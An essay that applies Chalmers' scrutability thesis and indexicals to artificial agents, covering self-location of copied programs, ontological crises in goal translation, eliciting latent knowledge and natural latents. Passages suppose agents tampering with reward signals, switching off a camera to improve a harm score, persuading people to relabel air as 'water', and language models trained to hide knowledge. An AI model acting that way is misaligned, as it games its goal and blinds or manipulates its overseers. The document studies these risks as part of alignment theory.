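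Philosophers disagree about how much self-location matters for action. In *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990), Ruth Millikan argues that an agent does not in general have to take account of her relation to an indexical's referent in order to act. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry maintains that some indexicals are essential, at least in the sense he originally intended. The scrutability thesis doesn't depend on who is right, because "I am the messy shopper" is true and Perry can't derive it from an objective description, whether or not he needs to believe it to stop walking.

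### How I closes the gap

Chalmers (2011), in *The Nature of Epistemic Space*, states the problem with a complete objective description of the world, d, and an indexical sentence such as "It is raining here now". A reasoner can't rule out a priori that d is true and it is raining here now, and she can't rule out that d is true and it isn't. Chalmers' solution is to extend the description to

d & "I am D1" & "now is D2"

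where D1 fits exactly one individual and D2 fits exactly one time. If D1 picks out Ana's body and D2 picks out noon on a certain day, P tells her whether drops of water are falling around that body at that moment. She doesn't need a separate clause for "here", since here is where she is now.

I also determines what many ordinary words refer to. Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that its rivers contain XYZ instead of H2O. Suppose Twin Earth is part of our universe and a woman there, Twin Ana, thinks and feels exactly as Ana does. PQT then describes one planet where people use the sound "water" for H2O and another where people use it for XYZ. When Ana says "water", she means the liquid in her own surroundings. If she supposes only PQT, she cannot tell which planet she is on, so she cannot tell whether water is H2O. Introspection doesn't help, because Twin Ana's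 experiences are the same.

The sentence "I am D1" solves the problem if D1 fits only the woman on the planet with H2O. Ana can then work out that the liquid she drinks and calls "water" is H2O. Twin Ana's version of I contains a different description, so she concludes that what she calls "water" is XYZ. Ana can also use the same sentence to work out which metal she calls "gold" and which trees she calls "elms", so the base does not need a clause for each of these words.

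D1 itself has to avoid such words. "The woman who drinks water" is useless, because Ana and Twin Ana would each accept it as a description of herself. Chalmers calls an expression Twin-Earthable if a speaker who isn't deferring to others could have a functional and phenomenal duplicate whose corresponding expression has a different extension. (The duplicate doesn't have to be physically identical. Twin Ana isn't, because much of the human body is water and hers contains XYZ instead.) A suitable D1 might use the language of physics to describe the molecules in Ana's body or the planets near her own.

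### Symmetrical worlds

In some universes, no description in the base vocabulary fits exactly one subject. Suppose one half of a universe is an exact rotated copy of the other, so that Ana has a counterpart who is like her in every way throughout her life. Any D1 that fits Ana then fits her counterpart too. Likewise, if history repeats itself exactly, forever, any D2 that fits this moment also fits a moment in every other cycle.

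In such cases, Chalmers replaces D1 with the most specific description available, which implies everything the base vocabulary can express about the individual. "I am D1" then narrows Ana's identity only to two people.

This seems to leave out no truth. Ana can ask whether she is in this half of the universe or the other one, but by "this half" she means the half she is in. Anything else she says about herself, her well or her distance from her counterpart is either true for both women or false for both. If the liquids they called "water" were different, the two halves would differ too, and D1 could include the difference. Chalmers concludes that no sentence distinguishes the two cases and that they are the same epistemic possibility.

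The case is different if the symmetry ends. Suppose the two halves match until Friday, when Ana breaks her leg and her counterpart doesn't. Before Friday, Ana could not tell by observation which of the two women she is. But PQTI covers all of time, so D1 can be "the one who breaks her leg on Friday". The base then settles which woman Ana is, even before she could discover this herself.

### "This experience"

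Symmetry within one person's experience is more of a problem. Chalmers discusses David Austin's example of a subject whose symmetrical visual field contains two experiences as of red spots. She thinks of one of them, "That spot is red." Suppose one spot is red and the other is blue but looks red in the present light. An objective description could specify both spots and the experience each one causes. The subject can learn who she is from "I am D1", but both experiences are hers, so she still can't tell whether the spot she is thinking of is the red one.

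Q's description of what it is like to attend to one of the spots can't always settle which one she means, since she could attend equally to both and think, "This one is red and that one isn't." Chalmers therefore allows I to include *phenomenal demonstratives*, such as "This experience is D3". D3 could describe the experience by its cause, for instance as the one that comes from the blue spot. A thought that picks out two things may need two such clauses. They don't make the base much less compact, since "this" is one of a small group of primitive indexicals, along with "I" and "now".

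The conditional version usually doesn't need clauses specifying which experience the subject means. If one of two spots looks brighter, she can tell by introspection that she means the brighter one, and PQTI contains the rest. In the a priori version, she can't use introspection to find this out, so the clauses are needed more often.

### Centered worlds

A *centered world* is a possible world with an individual and a time marked as its center. Liao, borrowing a comparison from Lewis, likens an ordinary possible world to a plain map and marking a center to adding a "you are here" arrow.

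Chalmers uses centered worlds as one way to model scenarios. One considers a sentence from the point of view of the center. For example, if a world in which David Chalmers is a mathematician and George Bush is a philosopher is centered on Bush, "I am a philosopher" is true at this scenario. This holds even when Chalmers evaluates the sentence, because the scenario represents the possibility that Chalmers himself is in Bush's position.

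Chalmers makes the marks optional. People plausibly know only from experience that there are thinkers and that the universe has a history in time, so there should be scenarios without thinkers and scenarios without time. Neither kind could have both marks. There may even be a scenario in which nothing exists.

It isn't obvious what a center has to contain. According to Liao, one common account uses coordinates in space and time, but it fails if two individuals can be in the same place at once. Another uses a person and a time, but it fails for time travellers. Suppose Ana travels back ten years and sits down beside her younger self. One person then has two perspectives at one time, and only the older Ana can truly think, "I have come from the future." Liao considers two solutions. A center could list every feature that might distinguish two perspectives, or philosophers could accept centers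 as primitive. Liao argues that Lewis held the second view, although philosophers usually credit him with the person-and-time account.

The indexical truths in I face the same difficulty, because D1 fits Ana at both ages and D2 fits the moment when they meet. But the younger and older Ana have different experiences, so adding "This experience is D3" determines which one she is. The base can therefore handle time travellers without a general theory of centers, provided it may include "this".

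### Is "now = now" a priori?

If each scenario has one marked time, and "now" always picks out that time, then "now = now" is true in every scenario and should be a priori. Rinner (2025), in *Indexicals*, disputes this with the case of an ideal reasoner sitting in a fake time machine that she believes is real. She says "Now", presses the start button, notices that nothing has happened and finishes her sentence with "is now". She uses "now" for a period long enough to include both times she says it, so the sentence is true. But she couldn't have known this by reasoning alone, since for all she could tell beforehand, the machine might have worked. A fake teleportation machine raises the same problem for "here = here".

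A defender of centered worlds might say that the center should contain two times, because the two words are spoken at slightly different moments. These times would belong to the same period in the actual scenario and to different periods in a scenario where the machine works. Rinner answers with a case in which two people say "now" simultaneously, one of them while pressing the button. An ideal reasoner who hears them can't know by reasoning alone that they mean the same time, and a difference in when they speak can't explain this, because there is none.

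Chalmers suggested another reply to Rinner in correspondence. By the end of her sentence, the speaker has discovered something she could express as "now = then", and she wants to communicate this thought. Rinner objects that it is unclear what it would mean to re-evaluate the first "now" after she has finished the sentence. Any speaker would also have to rule out a journey through time between the two words. So every spoken "now = now" would express an empirical "now = then" thought, which is hard to combine with the view that "now" conventionally picks out the marked time.

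Chalmers' description of the case seems right, since the speaker wonders whether the moment she remembers is still the present one. It is less clear that this applies to every use of the sentence. Speaking takes time, but someone can apparently think that now is now without comparing a remembered moment with the present.

The objection targets Chalmers' theory of meaning and does less damage to scrutability. PQTI describes the fake machine and the sounds the speaker makes, and D2 specifies when she finishes. She can therefore work out from PQTI that she hasn't gone anywhere and that her sentence is true, whether or not "now = now" is a priori.

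### Where an artificial agent is

An operator can pause a program between two steps and restart it a week later with its memory unchanged. If the program read the clock before the pause and prints "The time is now 3 p.m." afterwards, the output is wrong. So whether the moment when a calculation starts is still "now" when it ends is an empirical question for such a program.

Much of the theory of artificial agents avoids questions of self-location. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, receives observations from its environment and acts on it but is not part of it, so it never has to locate itself there. In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant compare such an agent to Alexei, who is playing a video game. They contrast him with Emmy, who, like every real agent, lives inside the world she is trying to understand. Even with a complete physical history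 of her world, Emmy would still have to work out which events in it are her own observations.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave the name *naturalized induction* to the problem of how an agent can learn about a world that contains it. One proposal was to supplement each physical hypothesis with a bridge hypothesis, which states how physical events correspond to the agent's data. For example, it might state that the agent's observations are the contents of a certain part of a certain computer's memory. A bridge hypothesis plays much the same role as the indexical truths (I) in PQTI.

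Ana has one body and one stream of experience, so she seldom has to ask what kind of thing "I" picks out. For a program there are at least four candidates:

| "I" picks out | If someone copies the program | If someone moves the program to another machine | "My operator" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A process, meaning one particular run | Each run has its own "I" | "I" stays the same if the run continues | Whoever is in charge of this run |
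| A hardware instance | Each machine has its own "I" | "I" changes | Whoever is in charge of this machine |
| An input channel | Each channel has its own "I", but copies on one channel share it | "I" stays the same if the channel moves too | Whoever has authority over this channel |
| A policy, meaning a rule that gives an output for every series of inputs | All copies share one "I" | "I" stays the same | Several people, if the copies have different operators |

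Pausing makes little difference to most of these candidates, although it is debatable whether a paused process still exists. Running one program in lockstep on three machines, as engineers do to guard against faults, is harder to classify, because there are three hardware instances and one policy, and there may be one process or three.

### Two copies with different operators

Suppose a company installs the same program on two machines, A and B. Ana operates A, and Ben operates B. The program's goal is "keep my operator informed". The two copies have had identical inputs so far, including a complete description of both machines and both operators. Now the machines' shared power supply develops a fault, and each copy should report it.

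If each copy writes to its own output port, and each port leads to the right screen, both operators get the message. Neither copy has to represent which machine it is on. This fits Millikan's claim that agents can often act without taking account of their relation to what an indexical refers to.

A problem arises if a report needs an address, because "my operator" could be Ana or Ben and the description of the machines doesn't determine which. The copies are identical, so they will choose the same address unless they use some random process. If they choose Ana's, she gets two messages and Ben gets none. If each copy instead picks an address at random, independently of the other, there are four equally likely outcomes. Both operators get a message in two of them, so the chance of informing both is one half.

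Sending the report to *both* addresses would inform everyone, but two of the messages would be unnecessary. This is the natural choice if "I" refers to the policy, because the goal then concerns both of the policy's operators. But it doesn't work if Ben is not allowed to see Ana's reports, because each copy then needs information about which operator is its own.

"I am the copy on machine A" would supply what is missing. An engineer could store each machine's name in a file that the program reads, which would also end the symmetry between the copies. But if she later copies the whole memory of A onto a third machine, the file there will still name machine A. A program needs a new "I am D1" after every copy, just as Ana needs a new "now is D2" at every moment.

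A complete description, even one that includes I, may not determine what a goal should mean after copying. Suppose Ana set the goal of informing "my operator" when there was only one copy, and someone later installed a second copy for Ben. "My operator" originally referred to Ana, but the word "my" is compatible with two readings of the goal. Whether the new copy should inform Ana or Ben depends on whether the goal concerned Ana herself or whoever has her job.

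### What if there is no experience to point to?

Experience limits what "I" can mean for a person. Ana is the subject of *this* headache, whatever else she is. Whether any program has experiences is an open question. If a program has none, Q contains nothing about what it is like to be that program, and "this experience" doesn't refer to anything. "I am D1" may still be available, because the definition of a centered world requires only a marked individual, who need not be conscious. But D1 could then describe a process, a machine, a channel or a policy, and no experience would help determine which.

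The closest substitute for "this experience" is probably "this input". An indexical truth for the copy on machine A might be "This input is the one that reached machine A at noon". The input to machine B could have the same content, just as the two spots in Austin's case can look exactly alike. The two inputs would still differ in cause and location, and the clause specifies which one is "this input".

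Given P, a reasoner who knows which input is "this" one can work out which process read it, on which machine, through which channel and under whose supervision. She still can't tell which of these things "I" picks out, but a designer can avoid the question by stating the goal without "I" or "my", for instance as "keep informed whoever operates the machine that received this input". The designer still has to choose between "machine" and "process", because the two goals would differ as soon as someone moved the program.

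A critic may doubt that a program without experiences can have thoughts about "this input". If it can't have thoughts, it isn't in a position to know anything, and the scrutability theses do not apply to it as a subject. An engineer could still reason about the program, but she would use her own indexical truths. She could suppose PQTI, with an I that locates her in front of a certain machine, and work out which operator belongs to which program.

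## Which version a goal-translation scheme needs

Even a goal that avoids "I" and "my" can become unclear when an agent changes its model of the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. Programmers state the agent's goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each state in its model. If the agent adopts a different model, the old function doesn't apply to the new states. De Blanc's example is an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on how the atoms there move. Atoms are not basic objects in quantum physics, so a quantum model may not include them.

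Programmers can avoid the problem by stating the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, which stay the same whatever model it adopts. AIXI, for example, maximizes a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, because the builders care about the temperature and the agent might tamper with the signal instead.

Chalmers' ideal reasoner starts with a description in a basic vocabulary and works out what is true in everyday terms. The agent similarly starts with a description in its new model's vocabulary and has to work out what is true in the terms of its goal. De Blanc doesn't mention scrutability and Chalmers doesn't discuss replacing an agent's model, so matching the versions of scrutability to kinds of goal translation is an inference from their work.

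### The long corridor

Let O₀ be the old model, O₁ the new one and U the utility function on O₀. De Blanc looks for a map φ from the states of O₁ to the states of O₀. The translated utility function is U∘φ, which gives each new state the utility of its corresponding old state. Often no single old state corresponds exactly to a new one, so φ can assign probabilities to several old states. A second map, φ⁻¹, goes from old states to new ones and need not be an exact inverse of φ.

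Good maps let each model do the other's predicting. Let B₀ˣ and B₁ˣ be the matrices that give the effects of an action x in the two models, and let S₀ and S₁ give the sensor readings in each state. Then the maps should make the following hold as nearly as possible, along with the corresponding formulas in the other direction:

B₁ˣ ≈ φ⁻¹ B₀ˣ φ

S₁ ≈ S₀ φ

The first line means that one can predict the effect of x in the new model by translating the state into the old model, applying x there and translating the result back.

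De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers there are five locations. The best map from ten runs of a simple search matched the ends with the ends, matched the new second and fourth locations with the old second and third, and split the new middle location almost equally between the old second and third. The translated goal gives the right end a utility of 1 and every other location 0, which seems correct.

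Other goals are harder to translate. Suppose the programmer had told the agent to stand in the third of the four locations. The same map gives the new fourth location a utility of 1 and the new middle one 0.496. The third of four locations is both one step from the right end and two steps from the left, but in a corridor of five these are different places, and the programmer may have cared about only one of these descriptions. De Blanc's map uses only the structure of the two models, so it cannot reflect which one the programmer meant. A scrutability thesis is about what follows from a concept, and a list of four utilities doesn't record which concept the programmer was using.

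De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states and unchanging sensors and actions, and it is too slow for large models.

### From solid carbon to quantum physics

*Ontology identification* describes an agent whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal seems easy to define, because one can measure diamond by counting the carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not nuclei. In the agent's model, a carbon atom is a basic object with the code 6, and the utility function counts the 6s bound to exactly four other 6s.

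Experiments then reveal that atoms have nuclei. A sensible agent would decide that carbon atoms are nuclei with six protons, together with their electrons, and would count those. *Ontology identification* calls this utility rebinding and offers no formula for it. For an agent that can consider only worlds of solid atoms, the simplest explanation of the experiments is that a gigantic computer made of solid atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the world that contains this computer.

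An agent that believes in nuclei also needs a utility function that distinguishes between nuclear worlds. Suppose its utility function gives them all the same value, and its credence is 0.999 in nuclear physics and 0.001 in solid atoms. All its plans are equally good if nuclear physics is true, so its 0.001 credence in solid atoms determines everything it does.

The nuclear model also raises the question of whether carbon-14 counts as carbon, which nobody could have asked about solid atoms. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than carbon-12 but forms the same bonds. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* stipulates that carbon atoms can have any number of neutrons, and it measures utility by how long they stay bound to exactly four other carbon atoms. On this measure carbon-14 is a poor material, because its atoms decay into nitrogen over thousands of years. Each decay removes one carbon atom from the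 count and leaves its four neighbours with only three carbon neighbours each.

In quantum physics, "bound" becomes a matter of degree. Certain atoms might have a 0.3 probability of being found bound together as a diamond and a 0.7 probability of being found apart. One could count this as 0.3 of a diamond. If one instead counted any diamond arrangement with a probability above zero as a diamond, the agent would find diamonds almost everywhere. Arbital leaves the definition to the reader, as long as it has no unforeseen maximum at things that people wouldn't intuitively call diamonds.

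### Four versions, four tasks

The inferential version asks for a verdict once the agent believes the new model. If it came to believe a full nuclear description of a jeweller's shop, it would be in a position to know which stones are diamonds. This is enough for an agent that stops acting until it has settled on a model. But de Blanc expects a practical agent to spread its credence over many models. To evaluate a plan a, such an agent has to calculate

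EU(a) = Σᵢ cr(Oᵢ) × EU(a | Oᵢ)

where EU stands for expected utility. The last term requires a utility function for every model with a credence above zero, including models that the agent will never fully believe. The agent therefore needs verdicts about models that it only supposes, which is what the conditional version provides.

The inferential version also fails for goals that the agent would violate by learning the description. For example, Ana might tell her household robot never to find out what is in her letters. A full description of the house includes the ink on every page, so a robot that had to learn the description to interpret its goal would violate that goal. In the conditional version, the robot can suppose various descriptions of the house and work out which camera angles would reveal the letters.

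With the conditional version, the agent may also use what it already knows. For example, it may have examined a thousand stones that jewellers call diamonds. If it supposes the nuclear model, it can work out that those stones consist of six-proton nuclei in a certain arrangement. It can then conclude, without a definition of "diamond", that diamonds have this structure if the model is right.

In the a priori version, the agent can't rely on having examined those stones. The designers could frontload a record of the stones and of what people called them. Chalmers would then have to remove this record, because he wants a compact base for all truths. The designers of a diamond maximizer can leave it in, even if it describes a thousand sample diamonds. The scheme therefore needs less than a priori scrutability from a compact base.

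The a priori version would still have one advantage, which is that it wouldn't depend on hidden empirical assumptions. Heck's objection about habits of inference seems especially relevant to a trained neural network, whose judgments may depend on regularities in its training data that it has never represented as beliefs. If designers can't identify such an assumption, they can't record it, and the network's verdicts may go wrong when the new model describes circumstances in which the assumption fails, even if all the recorded evidence is still correct.

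The generalized version asks for verdicts on models that nobody yet expects, including models of worlds very unlike ours.

| Version | What the agent can do | When this is enough | What it adds that the agent may not need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferential | Identify diamonds once it believes the new model | It can stop acting until it has settled on a model | Nothing, but it omits verdicts on uncertain models |
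| Conditional | Identify diamonds in a model that it supposes, using what it already knows | It faces only a few models, and people can correct it | Verdicts on every truth, not only truths about diamonds |
| A priori | Identify diamonds from the description and its concept | It can't rely on any earlier evidence | Independence from samples that designers could simply record |
| Generalized | Do this for any scenario | Nobody can correct it later | Verdicts on worlds it will never take seriously |

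### When correction ends

After deployment, conditional verdicts on the models the agent currently takes seriously are enough, provided that it can stop and its operators can correct it. When a new theory appears, the agent supposes it is true, works out what would count as diamond, and asks about doubtful cases. *Ontology identification* points out a difficulty with this option. If the agent's goal describes programmers as made of carbon atoms and its new model contains only quantum fields, it may not be able to find anyone to ask. The agent therefore has to translate "programmer" correctly before it can get help with "diamond".

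If nobody can correct the agent later, the designers have to settle the translation in advance for every model it might adopt. De Blanc suggests that the programmer could specify a whole family of models and have the utility function automatically translated to all of them before switching the agent on. This is like the generalized version, but restricted to one family. The unrestricted version covers more than any agent needs, since it includes scenarios with no matter or no time, but designers may not know which models they can leave out. A family of models written down in 1890 would have omitted quantum fields, which physicists have known about for less than a century.

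So the requirement changes when reliable correction ends, whether or not deployment has begun. That could be long before deployment if the designers can no longer understand the model the agent is learning. *Ontology identification* also predicts that the problem will arise long before the agent discovers any new physics, because the agent will probably first find a more efficient way to represent the diamonds it already knows about.

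Chalmers' work suggests a check that designers could use while they can still correct the agent. He proposes that if an ideally rational person's concept stays the same, her credence in a claim using that concept after learning E should equal her earlier credence on the supposition of E. Before the agent adopts a model, designers could ask how confident it is that certain stones are diamonds if the model is true, then ask again afterwards. If its credence has dropped from 0.95 to 0.4, although it has learned only what it had supposed, then either it has reasoned badly at some point or "diamond" has changed meaning for it.

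### "No person is harmed"

"There is a diamond in the case" is a positive truth, so an agent that finds one doesn't have to know what else exists. But an agent that has checked everyone in its model of a building can't be sure that "No person is harmed" is true, because it may have missed someone asleep behind a partition. Chalmers' reasoner rules out such omissions with the "that's-all" truth, T.

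Chalmers' T wouldn't solve the problem for this agent. T is about PQI, which includes every person in the universe, so T can be true even if the agent's much smaller model omits the sleeper. The agent needs a completeness claim about its own model, such as "This model includes everyone my actions could affect". It also has to believe this claim, because supposing the building is empty doesn't make it safe to demolish.

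Suppose the agent is certain that nobody in its model is harmed and has a credence of 0.95 that the model includes everybody. If it has missed someone, it thinks the chance that someone it missed is harmed is 0.2. Its credence that no person is harmed is then

1 − 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.99

The missing 0.01 depends entirely on people the agent has no information about. If its utility function counts only the harm in its model, the agent also gains nothing by looking for them, and it could even improve its score by switching off a camera.

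The model may also lack Q, the truths about experience. A surgical robot could predict a patient's movements and heart rate without any representation of pain. If the patient is awake but paralysed by a drug, most of the usual signs of pain will be missing. Philosophers disagree about whether an ideal reasoner could work out from physics alone that she is in pain. The conditional version avoids that dispute because the robot can use what patients have reported after similar operations. But its model must still include the physiological details that distinguish this patient from an unconscious one, which a model that predicts only her movements leaves out.

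### What an ideal reasoner's verdict leaves out

If "There are diamonds in the case" is scrutable from the new model, ideal reasoning could reach the correct verdict on it. But scrutability doesn't supply a procedure a computer could run. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its sensory data, and *Ontology identification* points out that there is no general rule for finding diamonds inside an arbitrary program. The program might contain an accurate simulation of every atom in a format nobody can read. One suggestion is to restrict the agent to a language of objects, causes and categories, in the hope that the best model in that language will contain a category for diamond. A program could then search each new model for things with the right structure.

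A real agent also can't simulate every atom, or even store a complete description of a single grain of sand, so PQTI is no help to it. The agent would think about wings when designing an aeroplane and about atoms when doing chemistry, so it needs a way to connect several levels of description.

Optimization causes a different problem. If a translation is wrong about one plan in a thousand and the agent compares a million plans, about a thousand of its evaluations will be wrong. If ten of those errors each make a worthless plan look better than the plan that is actually best, the agent will choose one of those ten worthless plans. An ideal reasoner would make no such errors, but any practical substitute will make some, and a maximizer tends to choose plans that have been mistakenly rated too high.

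An agent with access to ideal verdicts can still go wrong by asking for the wrong ones. Suppose its goal is to keep a tank full of water. It should first work out what water is in the actual world, and then judge each plan by how much of that stuff would be in the tank. If it instead judged each plan by what people would then call "water", it could meet its goal by persuading everyone to call air "water". In Chalmers' terms, the agent should use the primary intension of "water" to choose between models of the world, and the secondary intension to evaluate what its actions would bring about. This application of his distinction to planning is another inference.

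### Is a tested mapping enough?

Engineers may reasonably reply that they don't need a theory of concepts, because they can train a mapping from the agent's model to human terms and measure how often it is right. People recognise diamonds without any philosophical guarantee, and if a mapping makes no mistakes on 3,000 random cases, one can be about 95 percent confident that its error rate on cases of that kind is below 0.1 percent. A tested mapping may be enough if the model changes slowly, the stakes are low and somebody can correct mistakes.

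The test is less informative about new kinds of cases, and some mistakes go undetected however much testing is done. Research on eliciting latent knowledge tries to get a model to report what it represents about the world when people can't check its answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains the difficulty by contrasting two ways a model might answer. A "direct translator" reports what the model represents, while a "human simulator" reports what a person would infer from the limited evidence. Suppose a thief replaces a diamond with glass, and the camera shows no difference. The direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is still there. If people judge every test question correctly, the two give the same answers, so the test can't show which one the engineers have trained.

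There is good evidence that language models represent more than they report. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work where simple linear probes recovered correct answers from a model's internal activations even though its outputs were wrong. By its own figures, *MechELK* (2026) identifies latent knowledge in 78.3 percent of cases where a model's answer is incorrect or evasive. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge, such as that the user was female, while denying that they had it. Their most effective techniques got the models to reveal the secret by supplying the beginning of a reply for them to continue.

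These results make a learned mapping more plausible, but the researchers could score the secret-knowledge experiments only because they had planted the secrets themselves. A goal-translation scheme also has to work when nobody knows the answer. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tries to address this by training a model with evaluators of varying quality, so that it can extrapolate to an "ideal" evaluator. That evaluator has a role similar to the ideal reasoner's and raises a similar question about how anyone could tell that the model has extrapolated to the right one.

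### Natural latents

Mathematical work on shared concepts offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on tests. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observables but explain those observables with different hidden variables, or latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses.

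Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the two halves of a gemstone, and Alice's concept is "diamond". Either half is enough to tell whether the stone is a diamond. Suppose also that Bob's latents account for everything the halves have in common, so that once he knows the latents, examining one half tells him nothing more about the other. Bob's latents must then contain any information that appears in both halves, including whether the stone is a diamond, even if he has never used the concept. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. If Alice's latent also accounts for everything the halves have in common, Bob's latents are guaranteed to determine hers only if each half alone determines it. This is because Bob might use a complete description of one half as his latent, and Alice's latent would have to be a function of that too. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it meets both conditions.

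The result also holds approximately. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and finds the median of each. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median, where one bit is the uncertainty of a single fair flip. The theorem implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

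Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to make their concepts compatible with future theories. Though they don't draw the comparison, doing this for goals would resemble generalized scrutability, since it covers models nobody has thought of yet. But the guarantee applies only to models that agree about X₁ and X₂, and agents often change models because the old one made wrong predictions. The designers would have to choose observables that the old model already predicted correctly. The guarantee is also an average over expected cases, so a small error in bits can hide a large error about a rare case, such as a stone of pure carbon-14 that only a diamond maximizer would make. A harm that leaves no trace in one of the observables doesn't satisfy the condition.

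Approximate agreement about the observables isn't enough either. *Natural latents are not robust to tiny mixtures* describes a channel that carries a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other that the two are unrelated, but each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. Their predictions differ by only about 50 bits on a standard measure, yet their natural latents differ by a million bits. A commenter replied that the agents have very different views of the world, and that a sensible agent would keep the two hypotheses separate instead of looking for one latent to cover both.

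Another recent result concerns latents that are partly random. *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, from August 2026, announces a proof that if such a latent is approximately natural, some deterministic function of the observables is too, with a total error at most C times as large. An earlier proof, with C = 9, contained an invalid step. The new proof has C = 1771. Language models helped to produce it, and the proof checker Lean accepts it. Commenters later reported lowering C to 96 and showing that it must be at least 1.948. If the original error is 0.001 bits, C = 1771 gives a bound of 1.771 bits, which is more than the 1 bit a yes-or-no concept can carry, while C = 96 gives a bound of 0.096 bits.

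Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation extends the idea to many concepts. It assigns each latent to the set of observations that it helps to explain, and scores a model by how little unnecessary information the latents for each set contain. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* shows that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's. Under his theorem, if two models have perfect scores, each concept in one, together with the more general concepts above it, is a function of the corresponding group in the other. *Research directions in condensation* calls for less artificial examples and notes that, under weaker conditions, determining one latent in one model may take several latents in the other. That would be acceptable for translating a goal, because the new model only has to determine the old concept. According to *Condensation and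 relevance*, both theories start by assuming that the agents agree about a few given variables, such as instrument readings, so those variables still have to be chosen well.

### Goals with no determinate translation

Some critics doubt that there is always a correct translation to find. *A critique of Chalmers and Jackson's account of concepts* argues that their account doesn't fit the natural kind terms of biology, because it neglects differences between speakers and can't adequately explain how changing a term's meaning can be rational. The paper proposes that the purpose for which scientists use a term is part of its meaning. Heck traces to Putnam the related question of whether a concept can stay the same through a wholesale change of theory.

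Suppose Ana tells an agent to protect every species of bird in a valley. Biologists who define species by interbreeding count twelve, and biologists who define them by ancestry count fourteen. Ana may never have thought about the difference, and perhaps nothing in her use of "species" favours either count. She would probably prefer fourteen if her purpose is to preserve genetic variety, but she may not have a purpose that precise.

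Chalmers extends his thesis to indeterminate sentences by holding that if a sentence is determinately indeterminate, one can work that out from the base. An ideal agent would then discover that "species" has no settled application in the valley and could ask Ana to choose. Sometimes it could avoid the question. For example, a diamond maximizer that is unsure whether carbon-14 counts as carbon can use only carbon-12, which counts on every reading.

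The agent can't always find such a safe option. *Ontology identification* compares carbon-14 with chimpanzees, which have many but not all of the mental capacities of people. An agent that describes persons in terms of brain regions and abilities has to decide whether "No person is harmed" covers chimpanzees. If a medical trial would harm forty chimpanzees but save a human patient, counting chimpanzees as persons rules out the trial, and the patient may die without it. More facts about chimpanzee brains might not settle the matter, because the people who set the goal may never have decided how much chimpanzees should count.
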